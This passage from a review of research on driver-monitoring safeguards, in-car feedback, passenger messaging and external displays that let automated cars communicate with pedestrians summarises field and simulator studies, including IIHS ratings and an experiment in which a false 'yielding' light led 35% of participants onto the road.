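Colley and colleagues pointed out in earlier work that an abstract display may also hide where the uncertainty comes from. A falling bar doesn't show whether the problem is fog, a faded lane marking or an odd shape ahead, so the driver has to search for the cause. The researchers tried colouring the objects that the software had recognised in the driver's view of the road. This improved awareness without changing trust or mental workload.

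A display of the software's uncertainty works only if the software can detect that uncertainty. Such a display could have shown the repeated reclassification in Tempe, but in Philadelphia, where the software missed the stopped cars, it might have shown high confidence until just before the crash.

### Feedback through the steering wheel

*Haptic shared control* applies the idea of the horse and its rider to a steering wheel that the driver and the software both push on at the same time. This demands more of drivers than the hands-on rule in Victor and colleagues' experiment, where they could rest their hands on the wheel while the software steered. Victor and colleagues suggested shared control as a possible remedy.

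Some cars on sale have cooperative steering, which keeps helping when the driver moves the car sideways within its lane. In other cars, lane centring stops as soon as the driver steers. Mueller, a researcher at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, surveyed 1,260 owners who regularly used one type or the other. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports the results. Owners watched videos of driving on an empty road and of overtaking a pickup with a trailer, and said what they would do. When the pickup was weaving between the lane lines, owners with cooperative steering were 48% less likely than other owners to choose to stay hands-free.

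Most owners believed that their system was cooperative, whether or not it was. The design therefore seems to have influenced their habits without changing their mental model. One plausible reason is that drivers become reluctant to steer if they have to switch the system back on each time they do. The design's influence is encouraging, given how little the training on the test track achieved.

The comparison covers only four makers, with Ford and Nissan in the cooperative group and General Motors and Tesla in the other, so some of the difference may come from who buys which car. Each group did include one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel. The owners were also predicting their own behaviour, and they were not in danger when they answered.

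A badly designed steering wheel can produce the wrong feedback. In interviews with Tesla users for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one driver said it was hard to show the car that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off. A small turn of the wheel signals that the driver is paying attention, and a slightly larger one signals that the driver is taking over. In Norman's terms, this is a poor mapping, since the driver has to guess how far to turn the wheel to show attention without taking over.

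### How well cars on sale keep drivers involved

IIHS rated the safeguards in 14 partial automation systems in its first round of ratings, described in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). It rated one system acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

The engineers check whether the car detects that the driver is looking down, or that the driver's face or the camera is covered. For hands-free systems, they also have the driver hold a foam block the size of a phone. When the driver disengages, the car should give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a message, within 10 seconds. Before 20 seconds it should add a third kind of alert or start an emergency slowdown, and in any case it should be slowing by 35 seconds. Other criteria require the driver to start or confirm lane changes, favour cooperative steering, and rule out using the system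 without a seat belt or automatic emergency braking.

The table gives some of the scores from IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*. The overall rating also depends on areas that the table leaves out.

| System and car | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures | Cooperative steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate, LS | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable | Good |
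| GM Super Cruise, GMC Sierra | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good | Poor |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link, Ariya | Marginal | Marginal | Acceptable | Marginal | Good |
| Ford BlueCruise, Mustang Mach-E | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Good |
| Tesla Autopilot, Model 3 | Poor | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Poor |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta), Model 3 | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable | Poor |

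The Tesla scores apply to software from before the December 2023 recall, so they don't measure the remedy.

No system scored better than Ford's BlueCruise for driver monitoring, and its reminders were good. But it failed to notice the foam block, just as it apparently missed the phone in the fatal Philadelphia crash. IIHS timed the reminders while a driver deliberately looked away, which is easier to detect than the short glances in the fatal San Antonio crash. IIHS also wants these systems to stop working above 80 mph, but BlueCruise's problem with stationary vehicles begins at 65 mph.

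More fundamentally, the ratings mostly cover where drivers' eyes and hands are and how the car responds when they stray. None of the published criteria covers whether drivers know which hazards the car won't respond to. The attentive drivers in Victor and colleagues' study could have crashed even in a car with excellent reminders.

The ratings also have limited commercial importance. IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026), which announced the institute's main safety award for the Kia Telluride and Tesla Model Y that September, does not list the ratings among the award's requirements.

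Better supervision has not yet made partial automation a safety feature. IIHS found that partial automation added no benefit beyond that of crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. In June 2026 Jessica Jermakian, who heads IIHS's vehicle research, said of adaptive cruise control and lane centring that "we don't see a benefit", according to Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*.

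### Passengers with no controls

A passenger in a driverless car cannot prevent a crash, so researchers mostly measure comfort, understanding and trust. The hard part of designing spoken messages is deciding when not to play them.

In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) put 41 people in the passenger seat of a virtual-reality car. Each experienced 12 events, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, while watching the road, doing a phone task with regular breaks, or watching a video. One version of the car spoke immediately about every event. The other spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing.

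Passengers found the selective version more appropriate and much less disruptive, and their trust was about the same in both versions. That suggests a car can leave out some explanations without losing trust, although a study of 41 people could easily miss a small loss. Hamid and colleagues chose when the car would speak and recorded every message in advance. A real car would have to infer what its passenger was doing, and it would sometimes be wrong.

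Silence is also a poor default for some passengers. It made sense for a person watching the road, who could see the pedestrian, but a blind passenger would not know why the car had stopped. *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* (2026) deals with this group, who must rely on sound for much of what others learn from a screen.

Colley and colleagues studied what to show on the windscreen. In an online experiment, 74 people watched simulated rides on three days. The possible displays included the car's planned path, what it had detected, and where it expected pedestrians and other cars to go. In some groups an algorithm proposed a design, the participant rated it, and the algorithm used the rating to propose another, for up to 20 rounds on the first day. Some participants continued this process on the other two days, while others kept the design they had.

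On the first day, ratings were similar in all the conditions, including one with no display. By the end, people whose display had continued to adapt gave better ratings for trust, perceived safety, predictability and mental workload. The experiment had 11 combinations of starting condition and later treatment, with about seven people in each, so it can't show reliably which starting condition works best.

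The algorithm's objectives are a bigger concern. It searched for designs that people would trust and feel safe with, and their ratings did not depend on how well the car drove. With a worse car, it would still search for a display that made passengers trust the car. This does limited harm to robotaxi passengers, who can do little about their safety beyond deciding whether to get in. In a car with a supervising driver, it could encourage the misplaced trust that preceded the test-track crashes.

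Language models could replace recorded messages with conversation. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) draws on experiments in which these models talk to drivers to counter fatigue or negotiate with passengers over what the car should do. A passenger could ask why the car had stopped, and the answer would narrow the gulf of evaluation more than any fixed set of messages.

But if the language model is separate from the driving software, it may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the stop. The voice is also part of the system image, so someone who has just had an intelligent conversation with a car may assume that it drives with the same intelligence. *The Agent Is Not Your Driver* (2026) addresses what a humanlike agent implies about the car's abilities. If a trial measured only whether passengers liked and trusted the agent, trust based on this false impression would count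 as a success.

### Whether more information overloads people

A common objection to all this feedback is that it distracts or annoys people. Two studies support this objection. The students in Koo and colleagues' experiment drove best with the pair of messages that also made them feel worst, and the passengers in When2Talk disliked being told about everything.

Measurements of mental workload suggest that the type of information matters more than the amount. Researchers usually measure workload with a questionnaire on which people rate things like mental demand and effort. In earlier experiments that Colley and colleagues describe, showing the car's own planned path increased trust, whereas showing the predicted paths of other road users increased workload. The planned path is a single line showing what passengers most want to know, while the predicted paths add a line for every car and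 pedestrian in view, most of which don't affect the ride.

Low workload is not always good for a supervising driver, because a display that takes no effort may worsen the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described. Annoyance is a more serious problem, because irritated drivers find ways to bypass a system. One Tesla user in the interviews described the reminders as the car getting "mad at you" before it "kicks you out".

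### What a short drive leaves out

Victor and colleagues' drivers supervised the car for 30 minutes, and Koo and colleagues' students drove for about as long. Some experiments are much shorter. *Adaptive automation*, which tested a system that switches itself on when a driver looks away, used drives of just under six minutes with no other traffic and no emergencies. The San Antonio driver and the Uber operator had far longer to get used to their cars than the participants in these experiments.

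Longer exposure could make the results worse or better. If half an hour without a fault can outweigh explicit training, a year without one may outweigh it even more, and drivers may stop noticing a chime that worked in the first week. But an owner may also see the car drift or brake for no reason several times a month, and learn its limits better than they would from training. The lane drift on the test track did not have that effect, but it was a single event.

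Without real danger, people may also let a test car hit a garbage bag that they would have swerved around on a motorway. On the other hand, they may watch more carefully than usual when a researcher is sitting behind them.

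## Field studies of pedestrians, human drivers and cars that seem to have no driver

Many proposals for external interfaces start from the idea that driverless cars lose a way to communicate with pedestrians, because there is no human driver to make eye contact, nod or wave them across. Road authorities in California, Arizona and Alberta have encouraged this view by telling pedestrians to make eye contact with drivers. How much is lost depends on how often people in traffic exchange such signals, which researchers can measure by watching from the kerb and counting them.

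### What drivers and pedestrians exchange today

Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, observed pedestrians and drivers at six places in Leeds, Athens and Munich where no traffic light settled who went first. One observer watched the pedestrian and another watched the driver. The researchers analysed 701 interactions in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approached the same piece of road at about the same time. No driver honked and only two flashed their lights. About 4% of drivers and 6% of pedestrians made a hand gesture. A smaller field study by Dey and Terken (2017) similarly found that 96% of pedestrians at a crosswalk made no gesture to drivers, and that no driver gestured to them.

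Lee and colleagues dropped eye contact from their checklist after a pilot study because observers couldn't be sure when it had happened. About 89% of the pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle, but a turned head looks much the same whether the person is watching the driver's eyes or the front bumper. The researchers therefore questioned 144 pedestrians who had just crossed. Only 27% reported eye contact with the driver, and about half of those questioned in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver.

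A pedestrian who looks for the driver's eyes may be too far away to see them. If a car is travelling at a steady 50 km/h and a woman needs 2.9 seconds to cross its lane, she has to set off while it is at least 40 metres away. At that distance a human iris, which is about 12 millimetres wide, takes up roughly one minute of arc, about the finest detail that normal eyesight can resolve. Reflections on the windscreen make it harder to see. She might notice that the driver's head is turned towards her, but not where the driver is looking. At 10 metres the iris looks four times as wide, and if the car is also moving slowly, she has time to look.

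Lee and colleagues caution that the sites they studied had speed limits of about 50 km/h, and that people may signal more in slow traffic or when neither side will go first. This fits earlier work reviewed by Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues (2018) in *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians*, in which pedestrians tended to rely on eye contact at low speeds and on the vehicle's behaviour at higher ones. In another study they cite, 84% of pedestrians sought eye contact with drivers.

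Rare signals can still matter. A driver who meets 25 pedestrians a day and gestures to 4% of them makes one gesture a day, which may well come in the one encounter that movement had failed to settle. In *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, Lee and Domeyer summarise several studies from 2024 and 2025 that support this possibility. They conclude that people start with movement and add more explicit signals as they get closer to each other. In one of these studies, drivers and pedestrians in American traffic exchanged cues in both directions in 60% of encounters. That figure is much higher than Lee and colleagues' 4% and 6% mainly because it counts movement and gaze as well as waving.

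### Movement as gesture, and the four-way stop

Drivers also gesture by how they move the car. In 2017, Risto and colleagues described how a driver may stop well short of the line to show that she intends to wait, or let the car creep forward to claim the next turn. In both cases, the driver exaggerates the car's motion to communicate with other people.

Two of Risto's co-authors, Erik Vinkhuyzen and Melissa Cefkin, belonged to a group of social scientists at Nissan's research centre in Silicon Valley, which also collaborated with Norman's design laboratory in San Diego. The group's job was to help Nissan's automated cars fit into city traffic. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin's *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* describes how the group filmed junctions, interviewed passers-by, and travelled with people who later watched the recordings and commented on them.

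At an American four-way stop, drivers are supposed to go in the order they arrive. The group found that drivers often break this rule in a way nobody minds, which it called "piggybacking". Suppose a red car is crossing in front of a blue car, which is next in the queue. A yellow car that arrived after the blue one, but whose path is clear, goes at the same time as the red car. This doesn't delay the blue car, which couldn't have moved yet anyway. Nissan's engineers were keen to program this, since their software already kept track of the queue.

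Other behaviour was much harder to turn into rules. In one recording, two women step into the road and stop, and one of them points down the street. The waiting driver sees that they are working out where to go, and drives on. Software that tracks each woman as a separate moving object may classify both as crossing. In another recording, a woman takes a large step into the road from behind a parked car, and a human observer can tell that she is walking round to the driver's door. An external interface can't solve these perception problems, because a car that misclassified the two women would display "I am going to yield" to people who weren't crossing.

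The best evidence for adding a signal comes from a negotiation in which movement was no longer informative. A driver and a couple on foot were waiting at a four-way stop. The woman held her partner back and waved the driver on, but the driver waved them across instead, and they went. The researchers designed a light strip to let a car negotiate in this way, but the car could not perceive people continuously enough or adapt quickly enough, so they settled for a strip that shows the car's intention. This is a much weaker tool, because the driver's wave answered the woman's offer, whereas a strip already showing "waiting" would not have changed when she waved.

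The group tried the strip on a remote-controlled toy car in its own building, and Nissan put a version on a concept car unveiled in Tokyo in October 2015. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin, who invented the strip, called it an open question whether it adds anything useful to what people can already tell from a car's movement. Their recordings show that people do negotiate with hand gestures, but Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin give no figures for how often.

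### Hiding the driver

*Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports a study of how people behave when the driver's seat looks empty, which observing human drivers can't show. In 2015, California still required a person in the driver's seat of every automated test car, so the Stanford University team hid the driver inside a fake car seat, an idea they took from a prank video. They shaped the seat from wire mesh and papier-mâché and covered it with an ordinary seat cover. The driver looked out through black see-through fabric in the headrest, wore black gloves and steered by the bottom of the wheel. The car was an electric Volkswagen with imitation sensors, stickers that read "Stanford Autonomous Car" and no external interface.

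The team worked at the exit of a campus car park, where pedestrians have right of way, and at a traffic circle full of cyclists. A coordinator watched for approaching pedestrians and told the driver by radio when to set off, so that the car would reach the crossing just as they did. Interviewers then stopped some pedestrians and began with open questions about the car, to avoid suggesting that it was driverless. Of the 30 people interviewed, 24 had noticed that no driver was visible and 26 thought the car was driving itself.

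Of the 67 people recorded on camera, only two clearly avoided walking in front of the car, both on the second day, when the driver approached faster, braked later, and sometimes moved forward again after stopping, just as someone was about to cross. People then slowed down, stopped, or looked for a driver in the car. Most still crossed, and they were surprisingly tolerant. One said of the car creeping forward that "if it were a person I'd have a really negative reaction".

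Rothenbücher and colleagues concluded that designers can probably do without special lights or robotic faces for most pedestrians, but might add a warning for the few who come too close looking for a driver. They also pointed out that pedestrians use eye contact both to learn whether the driver has seen them and to put pressure on the driver to stop. In a field experiment by Guéguen and colleagues, drivers were more likely to stop for a pedestrian who sought eye contact than for one who did not. Eye contact can't put pressure on software, but a car that is programmed to stop doesn't need the pressure, so losing it matters less than it seems.

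An important weakness of the Stanford study is that the team didn't film the same car with a visible driver. Seven researchers watched the recordings together and judged, without this baseline, that people crossed normally. The second day's results are also hard to interpret. They show that jerky driving confuses people, and a lamp signalling "waiting" would have made this worse if the car had then rolled forward.

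For *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Moore, Currano and colleagues drove a car disguised to look driverless in everyday traffic, again without an external interface. Some pedestrians were surprised and others didn't notice anything unusual, but all of them crossed in front of it. Moore and colleagues argued that a car's motion may be the only interface needed in routine encounters. A Dutch study of 130 people, *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020), found that pedestrians did change their behaviour around such a car, and that groups looked at it for longer than people walking alone.

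Pedestrians may behave normally only because they haven't noticed the empty seat, and recent studies suggest that many don't notice it. In a German experiment by Harkin and colleagues (2025), summarised by Lee and Domeyer, a disguised car turned at a junction with traffic lights, and only 18.7% of the pedestrians and cyclists questioned correctly identified it as automated. In a Dutch experiment by Berge and colleagues (2025), cyclists wore eye trackers, and 30% of them noticed the missing driver before the researchers prompted them. After prompting, the figure rose to 98%.

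This objection supports the case for motion, because people who didn't notice that the driver was missing can't have been depending on the driver's face. It does weaken any claim about how people will treat cars that they know to be automated. Harkin and colleagues did find small differences. People started crossing sooner in front of the apparently driverless car and turned their heads towards it more often, but they did not report feeling less safe.

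### Displays on real vehicles

Pedestrians may make little use of a display even when a vehicle has one. A team at Duke University fitted various displays to the front of a van with a disguised driver. Clamann (2017), in *Making driverless cars safe for pedestrians*, reported that only 12% of pedestrians used them to decide when to cross. Most judged the speed and distance of oncoming vehicles, as they usually do.

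Written messages also need large screens. American crossing signals have to be readable at 100 feet (30 metres), and Clamann calculated that "safe to cross" would need letters six inches high on a screen nearly four feet wide. In the earlier example of a car that brakes gently from 50 km/h, the pedestrian would need to read the message at 48 metres. By the same standard, the letters would have to be more than nine inches (24 centimetres) high and the screen about six feet wide, roughly the width of the car.

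Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *On face value*, ran a larger disguised-driver study on a British university campus. They filmed 520 pedestrians at three zebra crossings and one unmarked crossing point. Their electric Nissan had one of three displays or none at all:

- a cartoon face on the bonnet that looked around, smiled, and said "I am giving way" in a speech bubble
- a picture of a car on the bonnet with the words "giving way"
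- a strip of light above the windscreen that imitated a moving, blinking eye

Almost everyone crossed in front of the car, and more than 80% kept a steady pace with each display and with no display. Among 43 survey respondents who had been waiting to cross, 17 noticed the display before they decided and 10 said it influenced them. Of the 18 people who answered questions about the strip, 15 found it unclear.

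Pedestrians liked the face best, but it also held their attention. They looked at the car for an average of 2.9 seconds when it had a face and 1.9 seconds when it had no display, and took 8.5 seconds to cross instead of 7.6. Large and colleagues attributed this to curiosity. Looking longer is harmless in front of a stopped car on an empty road, but less so if another vehicle is coming in the next lane, because a pedestrian looking at the face isn't checking for traffic.

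The displays had little chance to help in this study. A researcher in the back seat switched them to "giving way" at the moment the car began to brake, so they gave no advance warning. The car also drove cautiously and gave way to everybody, which left little doubt for a display to remove. About 80% of respondents said the car's speed, distance or position had mattered most. But when the researchers asked what a future automated car should communicate, most of the answers were explicit signals such as gestures, lights and sounds. People may want these for reassurance, or they may not realise how little they use them now.

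Habibovic and colleagues obtained the most favourable results for a display, and their method explains much of the difference. They used a right-hand-drive Volvo with a dummy steering wheel on the left, where Swedish pedestrians expect the driver to be. The real driver sat on the right, and in "automated" mode the person at the dummy wheel read a newspaper. A one-metre light strip above the windscreen glowed white-yellow in the middle to show that the car was driving itself. The light spread outwards when the car was about to yield and shrank back when it was about to start moving.

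In the first experiment, nine people on a dead-end street imagined a zebra crossing and said whether they would cross. Eight noticed the light but couldn't work out what it meant until the researchers explained it. After that, everyone understood the yielding signal. Three of the nine said they would start crossing before the car had stopped, compared with one when the light was off.

The light showed that the car would yield from 45 metres away, but the car didn't brake until it was 20 metres away, about 7.5 seconds later at 12 km/h. It then braked so gently, at about 0.4 m/s², that the slowing would have been hard to notice. If the car had braked earlier or more firmly, the light would have made less difference.

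In the second experiment, 24 people crossed the roadway in a parking garage to reach a ticket machine and rated how safe they felt from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe). The table shows the median ratings.

| Who seemed to be driving | Car approaching | Car standing still |
|---|---|---|
| A driver who sought eye contact | 5 | 5 |
| The software, with no light | 3 | 4 |
| The software, with the light | 5 | 5 |

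The light therefore made people feel as safe as an attentive driver did. One participant said it was "almost like having eye contact with the driver". This is good evidence that trained people like a simple intent message at close range, but the comparison favored the light. The alternative was a person in the driver's seat reading a newspaper, which is more worrying than an empty seat because the driver seems distracted. The participants had also just heard the researchers explain the light's purpose. The ratings measure how safe people felt and don't show whether anyone crossed more safely.

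These results are compatible with those of Large and colleagues, because a light can reassure people without changing whether they cross, particularly if they were going to cross anyway. Reassurance still has some value, because a nervous pedestrian who waits for a complete stop delays both herself and the car. But it becomes dangerous if the light gives the wrong signal, and neither team tested that case.

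### Where the evidence for motion runs out

The case for relying on motion is strong in ordinary daylight encounters where the car slows early and smoothly. Drivers seldom signal in such encounters, pedestrians are often too far away to see the driver's eyes, and they cross much as usual when the car seems to have no driver. The case is weaker at close range, where the car may already have stopped and can't slow any further. Motion can also mislead. Habibovic and colleagues give the example of a car that slows down to turn, which a pedestrian may take as an offer to let her cross. A turn signal, which every car already has, would help her immediately, while an intent light that stayed off would help only if she had learned to expect one.

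The Stanford and Nottingham teams both worked in daylight, so pedestrians' behavior at night is largely untested. Rothenbücher and colleagues suggest that people cope without seeing a driver's face because they are used to doing so in the dark. That is plausible, but a pedestrian facing headlights also has more trouble seeing the car's movement and judging its speed. A signal lamp would be easier to see at night than at noon, so night is one of the better times to test whether it helps.

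Blind pedestrians can't see a car slow down, nor can they see the light strips, faces and written messages used in these experiments. The Stanford and Nottingham cars were electric, so they were also quiet at low speed. There is also little evidence about children. Lee and colleagues' observers judged only 12 of about 700 pedestrians to be under 13, and the disguised cars mostly drove around universities. A child who is still learning to judge speed might benefit from a clear signal, or might trust it too readily.

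Researchers also can't learn much about rare accidents from samples of this size. If they film 520 crossings and see no collision, a standard statistical rule puts the true rate at anything up to 3 in 520, or about one in 170. At that upper limit, someone who crossed in front of four such cars a day would be hit about every six weeks, so a study could miss a risk that no city would tolerate. Using a disguised driver makes the problem worse, because he sees the pedestrian and stops. He can imitate a hesitant car, as the Stanford driver did, but he could not ethically imitate software that has failed to detect someone.

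None of these researchers followed the same pedestrians for months or years. Most people in the disguised-driver studies were encountering a seemingly driverless car for the first time, and some photographed it. In a Mexican study that Large and colleagues cite, pedestrians played with the car to test its sensors. This curiosity will probably fade. People may also learn to use a light that they ignored at first, just as they once learned to use turn signals, so Clamann's 12% could underestimate what a familiar, standardised display would achieve. But familiarity could also lead people to stop checking whether the car is slowing down.

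## Experiments on displays that address people outside the car

A hidden driver always stops for the pedestrian, so experiments with disguised cars can't show what people do when a signal turns out to be false. Researchers can use simulators to study that and to repeat the same encounter dozens of times. Most research on external interfaces has taken place online or in virtual reality, and most of it concerns pedestrians. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026) reviewed 620 publications in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, of which 424 dealt with pedestrians, 73 with drivers and 51 with cyclists.

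### The virtual crossing

In the standard experiment, a participant wearing a headset stands at the kerb of a virtual street. A car approaches and either stops or drives past. In some trials, the car has a display that changes when it is going to stop. In the simplest version, participants don't cross but hold down a button for as long as crossing feels safe, which gives a continuous record of their judgement. In other versions, they steer themselves across with a hand controller or walk across a room with projection screens for walls. In video studies, people watch clips and press a key. Participants usually also rate how safe they felt, how much they trusted the car and how much mental effort the task took.

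A useful display gets people to cross sooner in front of a car that is stopping, without encouraging them to step in front of one that isn't. Most experiments show little about that risk because the display always matches what the car does.

### What people gain from a correct signal

In *External human–machine interfaces*, de Winter and Dodou (2022) base much of their case for displays on an experiment that de Winter and others published in 2019. Twenty-eight people held a button while virtual cars came towards them at 50 km/h. About one in seven cars stopped, starting to brake 35 metres away. The displays were a front brake light, a moving light bar, a smiley and the word "WALK". They changed when the car was 50, 35 or 20 metres away.

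Without a display, at most five of the 28 people felt safe when the stopping car was 20 metres away, 1.3 seconds after it began to brake. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a yielding car's apparent gap keeps shrinking even as the car slows. When a display had already changed by then, 11 to 20 felt safe. The gain was smaller over the whole encounter. People felt safe for 65% of an 8.4-second period without a display and 75% with one, a difference of about 0.8 seconds. Signals that came before the car began to brake helped most.

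The displays did not affect how safe people felt when a car drove past. But the displays on those cars never changed, so they gave people no reason to step into the road.

All these displays changed at a fixed distance. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, tested one that lights up only when the pedestrian and the car seem to disagree about who should go. The software first works out how much the pedestrian would have to speed up to reach the crossing point at the same moment as the car. If the car will be there in *T* seconds, and she is *d* metres away and walking at speed *v*, the acceleration she needs is

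*a* = 2(*d* − *vT*) / *T*²

Suppose a car is 20 metres from the crossing point at 7 m/s, so that *T* is 2.9 seconds, and a woman is 5 metres from it, walking at 1.2 m/s. She would need to accelerate at about 0.4 m/s² to reach the point by then. The larger the required acceleration, the more likely she is to wait. If it is well below zero, she has time to spare and will probably go. Sun and colleagues fitted the dividing line to 275 real encounters filmed by drones at junctions without traffic lights, and it sorted about 95% of the data correctly. They made the same calculation for the car, with the roles reversed.

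The software turns the results into two numbers between 0 (will wait) and 1 (will go), *p* for the pedestrian and *c* for the car, and combines them:

cooperation score = *p*(1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *p*)

The display lights up when the score is below 0.9. If *p* is 0.97 and *c* is 0.03, the score is 0.94, and the display stays dark because the two agree that she will go first. If *p* and *c* are both 0.1, each is waiting for the other, so the score is 0.18 and the display lights up.

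Thirty-two people tried the system in virtual reality. The table gives averages for the trials in which the car yielded.

| Measure | No display | "WALK" at 25 m | Adaptive "WALK" |
|---|---|---|---|
| From first look at the car to setting off | 6.9 s | 5.4 s | 4.8 s |
| From first look to the end of the encounter | 10.1 s | 8.8 s | 7.6 s |
| Self-rated attention to surroundings (0 to 10) | 7.3 | 6.3 | 7.0 |

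The adaptive display lit up in all of these trials, so its advantage over the fixed one came from its timing. Sun and colleagues describe one participant who had not yet looked at the car when the fixed message appeared, and who then paused to study it. The same person set off one second after the adaptive message appeared. An earlier signal is therefore not always better, because the pedestrian may not be looking yet.

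Both experiments tested only pedestrians. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) had the same 40 people act as pedestrians, drivers and cyclists, using a walking area, a steering wheel and a stationary bicycle. The automated car had a cyan light band on all four sides that pulsed when the car yielded. Pedestrians crossed a two-lane road, and cyclists rode straight on past automated cars that were turning across their path. Drivers wanted to turn left at an unmarked junction where, under German rules, each of three cars had to wait for another. In some trials bystanders stood nearby, and in others a cyclist or pedestrian cut across the participant's path.

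The light improved ratings in every role. On average, perceived safety rose from 0.6 to 1.6 on a scale from −3 to 3, trust rose from 3.0 to 3.7 out of 5, and mental demand fell from 10.2 to 7.8 out of 20. Drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds sooner with the light, but cyclists entered it 1.4 seconds later, and pedestrians' timing did not detectably change.

Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can serve all road users. The ratings support this, but the cyclists' delay is a reason for doubt. In some conditions, cyclists looked at the automated cars more when the light was present, so the light may have held their attention. They also complained about the simulator's slow brakes, which could have made them cautious. Some participants said the signal came too late, and Colley and colleagues recommend a "pre-signal" three to five seconds before the car arrives.

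### Text, symbols, lights, eyes, projection and sound

After the button task, the 28 participants in the 2019 experiment looked at still pictures of each display in its yielding state and said whether they would feel safe crossing. The table combines their answers with other findings on how people understand each kind of signal.

| Signal | Evidence on understanding or speed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
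| Text ("WALK") | 27 of 28 felt safe | Needs a shared language and has to be legible at a distance |
| Symbols | A walking figure and a raised hand did best in an online comparison with 200 people | Can mean different things in different cultures |
| Light bar | 17 of 28 felt safe | Abstract, so people have to learn it |
| Face or eyes | 22 of 28 felt safe with a smile; moving eyes cut decision time from 2.3 to 2.0 seconds in another experiment | Unclear whether the expression describes the car or advises the pedestrian |
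| Projection | Little comparative evidence | Bad weather and strong light |
| Sound | Visually impaired people preferred clear speech in one study | Street noise, and several cars sounding at once |

On the first encounter, people felt safe for longer with the text "WALK" than with any other display, but over nine encounters the four displays performed about equally well. A light bar is therefore a reasonable choice if every car uses the same one and people see it often, but it is less suitable for tourists or children. De Winter and Dodou also ask whether people under stress would fall back on what seems intuitive instead of what they have learned.

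The 2019 experiment can't show that words are clearer than lights, because "WALK" was both the only text and the only explicit instruction. A fairer comparison would include text that gives no instruction, such as "STOPPING". The front brake light was also oddly coloured, green while the car kept its speed and light cyan when it yielded, and seven people felt safe to cross when they saw the green. Researchers often recommend cyan because it has no established meaning in traffic, but some shades of it look green.

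Even short messages can be ambiguous. De Winter and Dodou list experiments in which people disagreed about whether the word "GO", an arrow or a red lamp described the car or told them what to do. Some people mistook light strips for sensors. According to the reviews that Tran and colleagues examined, few studies compare visual, auditory and tactile messages, and those studies are small, so there is little basis for saying whether a spoken message works better than a light.

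### When the signal is wrong

In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019) had 18 people attempt 12 virtual crossings, with a banknote in the road as an incentive. The car showed a green walking figure if it was going to stop and a yellow hand if it was going to drive on. For half the participants, the ninth display was wrong. The researchers alternated between the two possible errors, so only four or five people saw a green figure on a car that kept going.

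No collisions occurred. Trust and perceived safety fell sharply after the error but recovered within the three remaining trials, even though a display that is wrong once in 12 crossings is far too unreliable to use. The recovery surprised Holländer and colleagues, who called for more research on over-trust. The group was too small to show how many pedestrians would follow a false signal.

Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) give a better estimate in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*. They had 60 people walk across a simulated single-lane road in a projection room at the University of Leeds while a car approached at 48 km/h. A pulsing white light band came on in three-quarters of the trials in which the car yielded. For one group it came on a second before the car began to brake, and for the other a second after. In trial 37 the light came on but the car kept its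 speed.

Before the false signal, each participant had seen the light 18 times, and it had been correct every time. When the false signal came, 35% walked onto the road. People almost never entered the road when a car kept its speed with the light off, so the light was probably the reason they did so here. The light came on when the car was 38 metres away and 2.8 seconds from reaching them. At 1.2 m/s, crossing the 4.2-metre lane takes 3.5 seconds, so anyone who set off immediately at that pace would still have been in the lane when the car arrived.

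As in the earlier example with Bayes' rule, it was reasonable to trust a light with a perfect record. Kaleefathullah and colleagues had expected more people to step out in the group used to the early light, because that group had learned to act before the car slowed. They found no significant difference, but the groups had only 25 and 28 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

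The 35% figure is not a forecast for real streets. The researchers excluded seven people who had repeatedly walked in front of cars that weren't stopping, and the remaining participants knew that no car could hurt them. The researchers had also made the light brighter after people in pilot tests overlooked it, and a light that pedestrians don't notice can neither mislead nor help them.

### Several people and several vehicles

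A car's message about what it will do can be true and still mislead someone it isn't meant for, and more reliable software can't remove this risk. Kaleefathullah and colleagues give the example of a car that stops for one pedestrian while a second pedestrian, nearer to the car, thinks its light is meant for her.

Tran and colleagues found 43 publications on encounters with several pedestrians or vehicles, 40 of them from 2021 or later. De Winter and Dodou found no published study of two automated cars signalling to the same pedestrian.

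Norman doubts that more signals will help in heavy traffic. According to de Winter and Dodou, he and his colleague Emmenegger warned that with messages on the outside of cars "human attention becomes more scattered", and that people may miss a critical signal. Sun and colleagues found some evidence for this in an experiment where a human-driven car was approaching in the other lane. Participants said they paid less attention to their surroundings when the automated car had a fixed-distance display.

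The displays also affected how people behaved. In the trials where the automated car didn't yield, Sun and colleagues measured the time between when the participant and the human-driven car would reach the point where their paths crossed. The average was 2.9 seconds with the fixed display and 3.3 seconds with the adaptive one. With no display, half of the values were between 2 and 5 seconds. The fixed display helped people understand the automated car, but it left them a smaller margin in front of the human-driven car than the adaptive display did.

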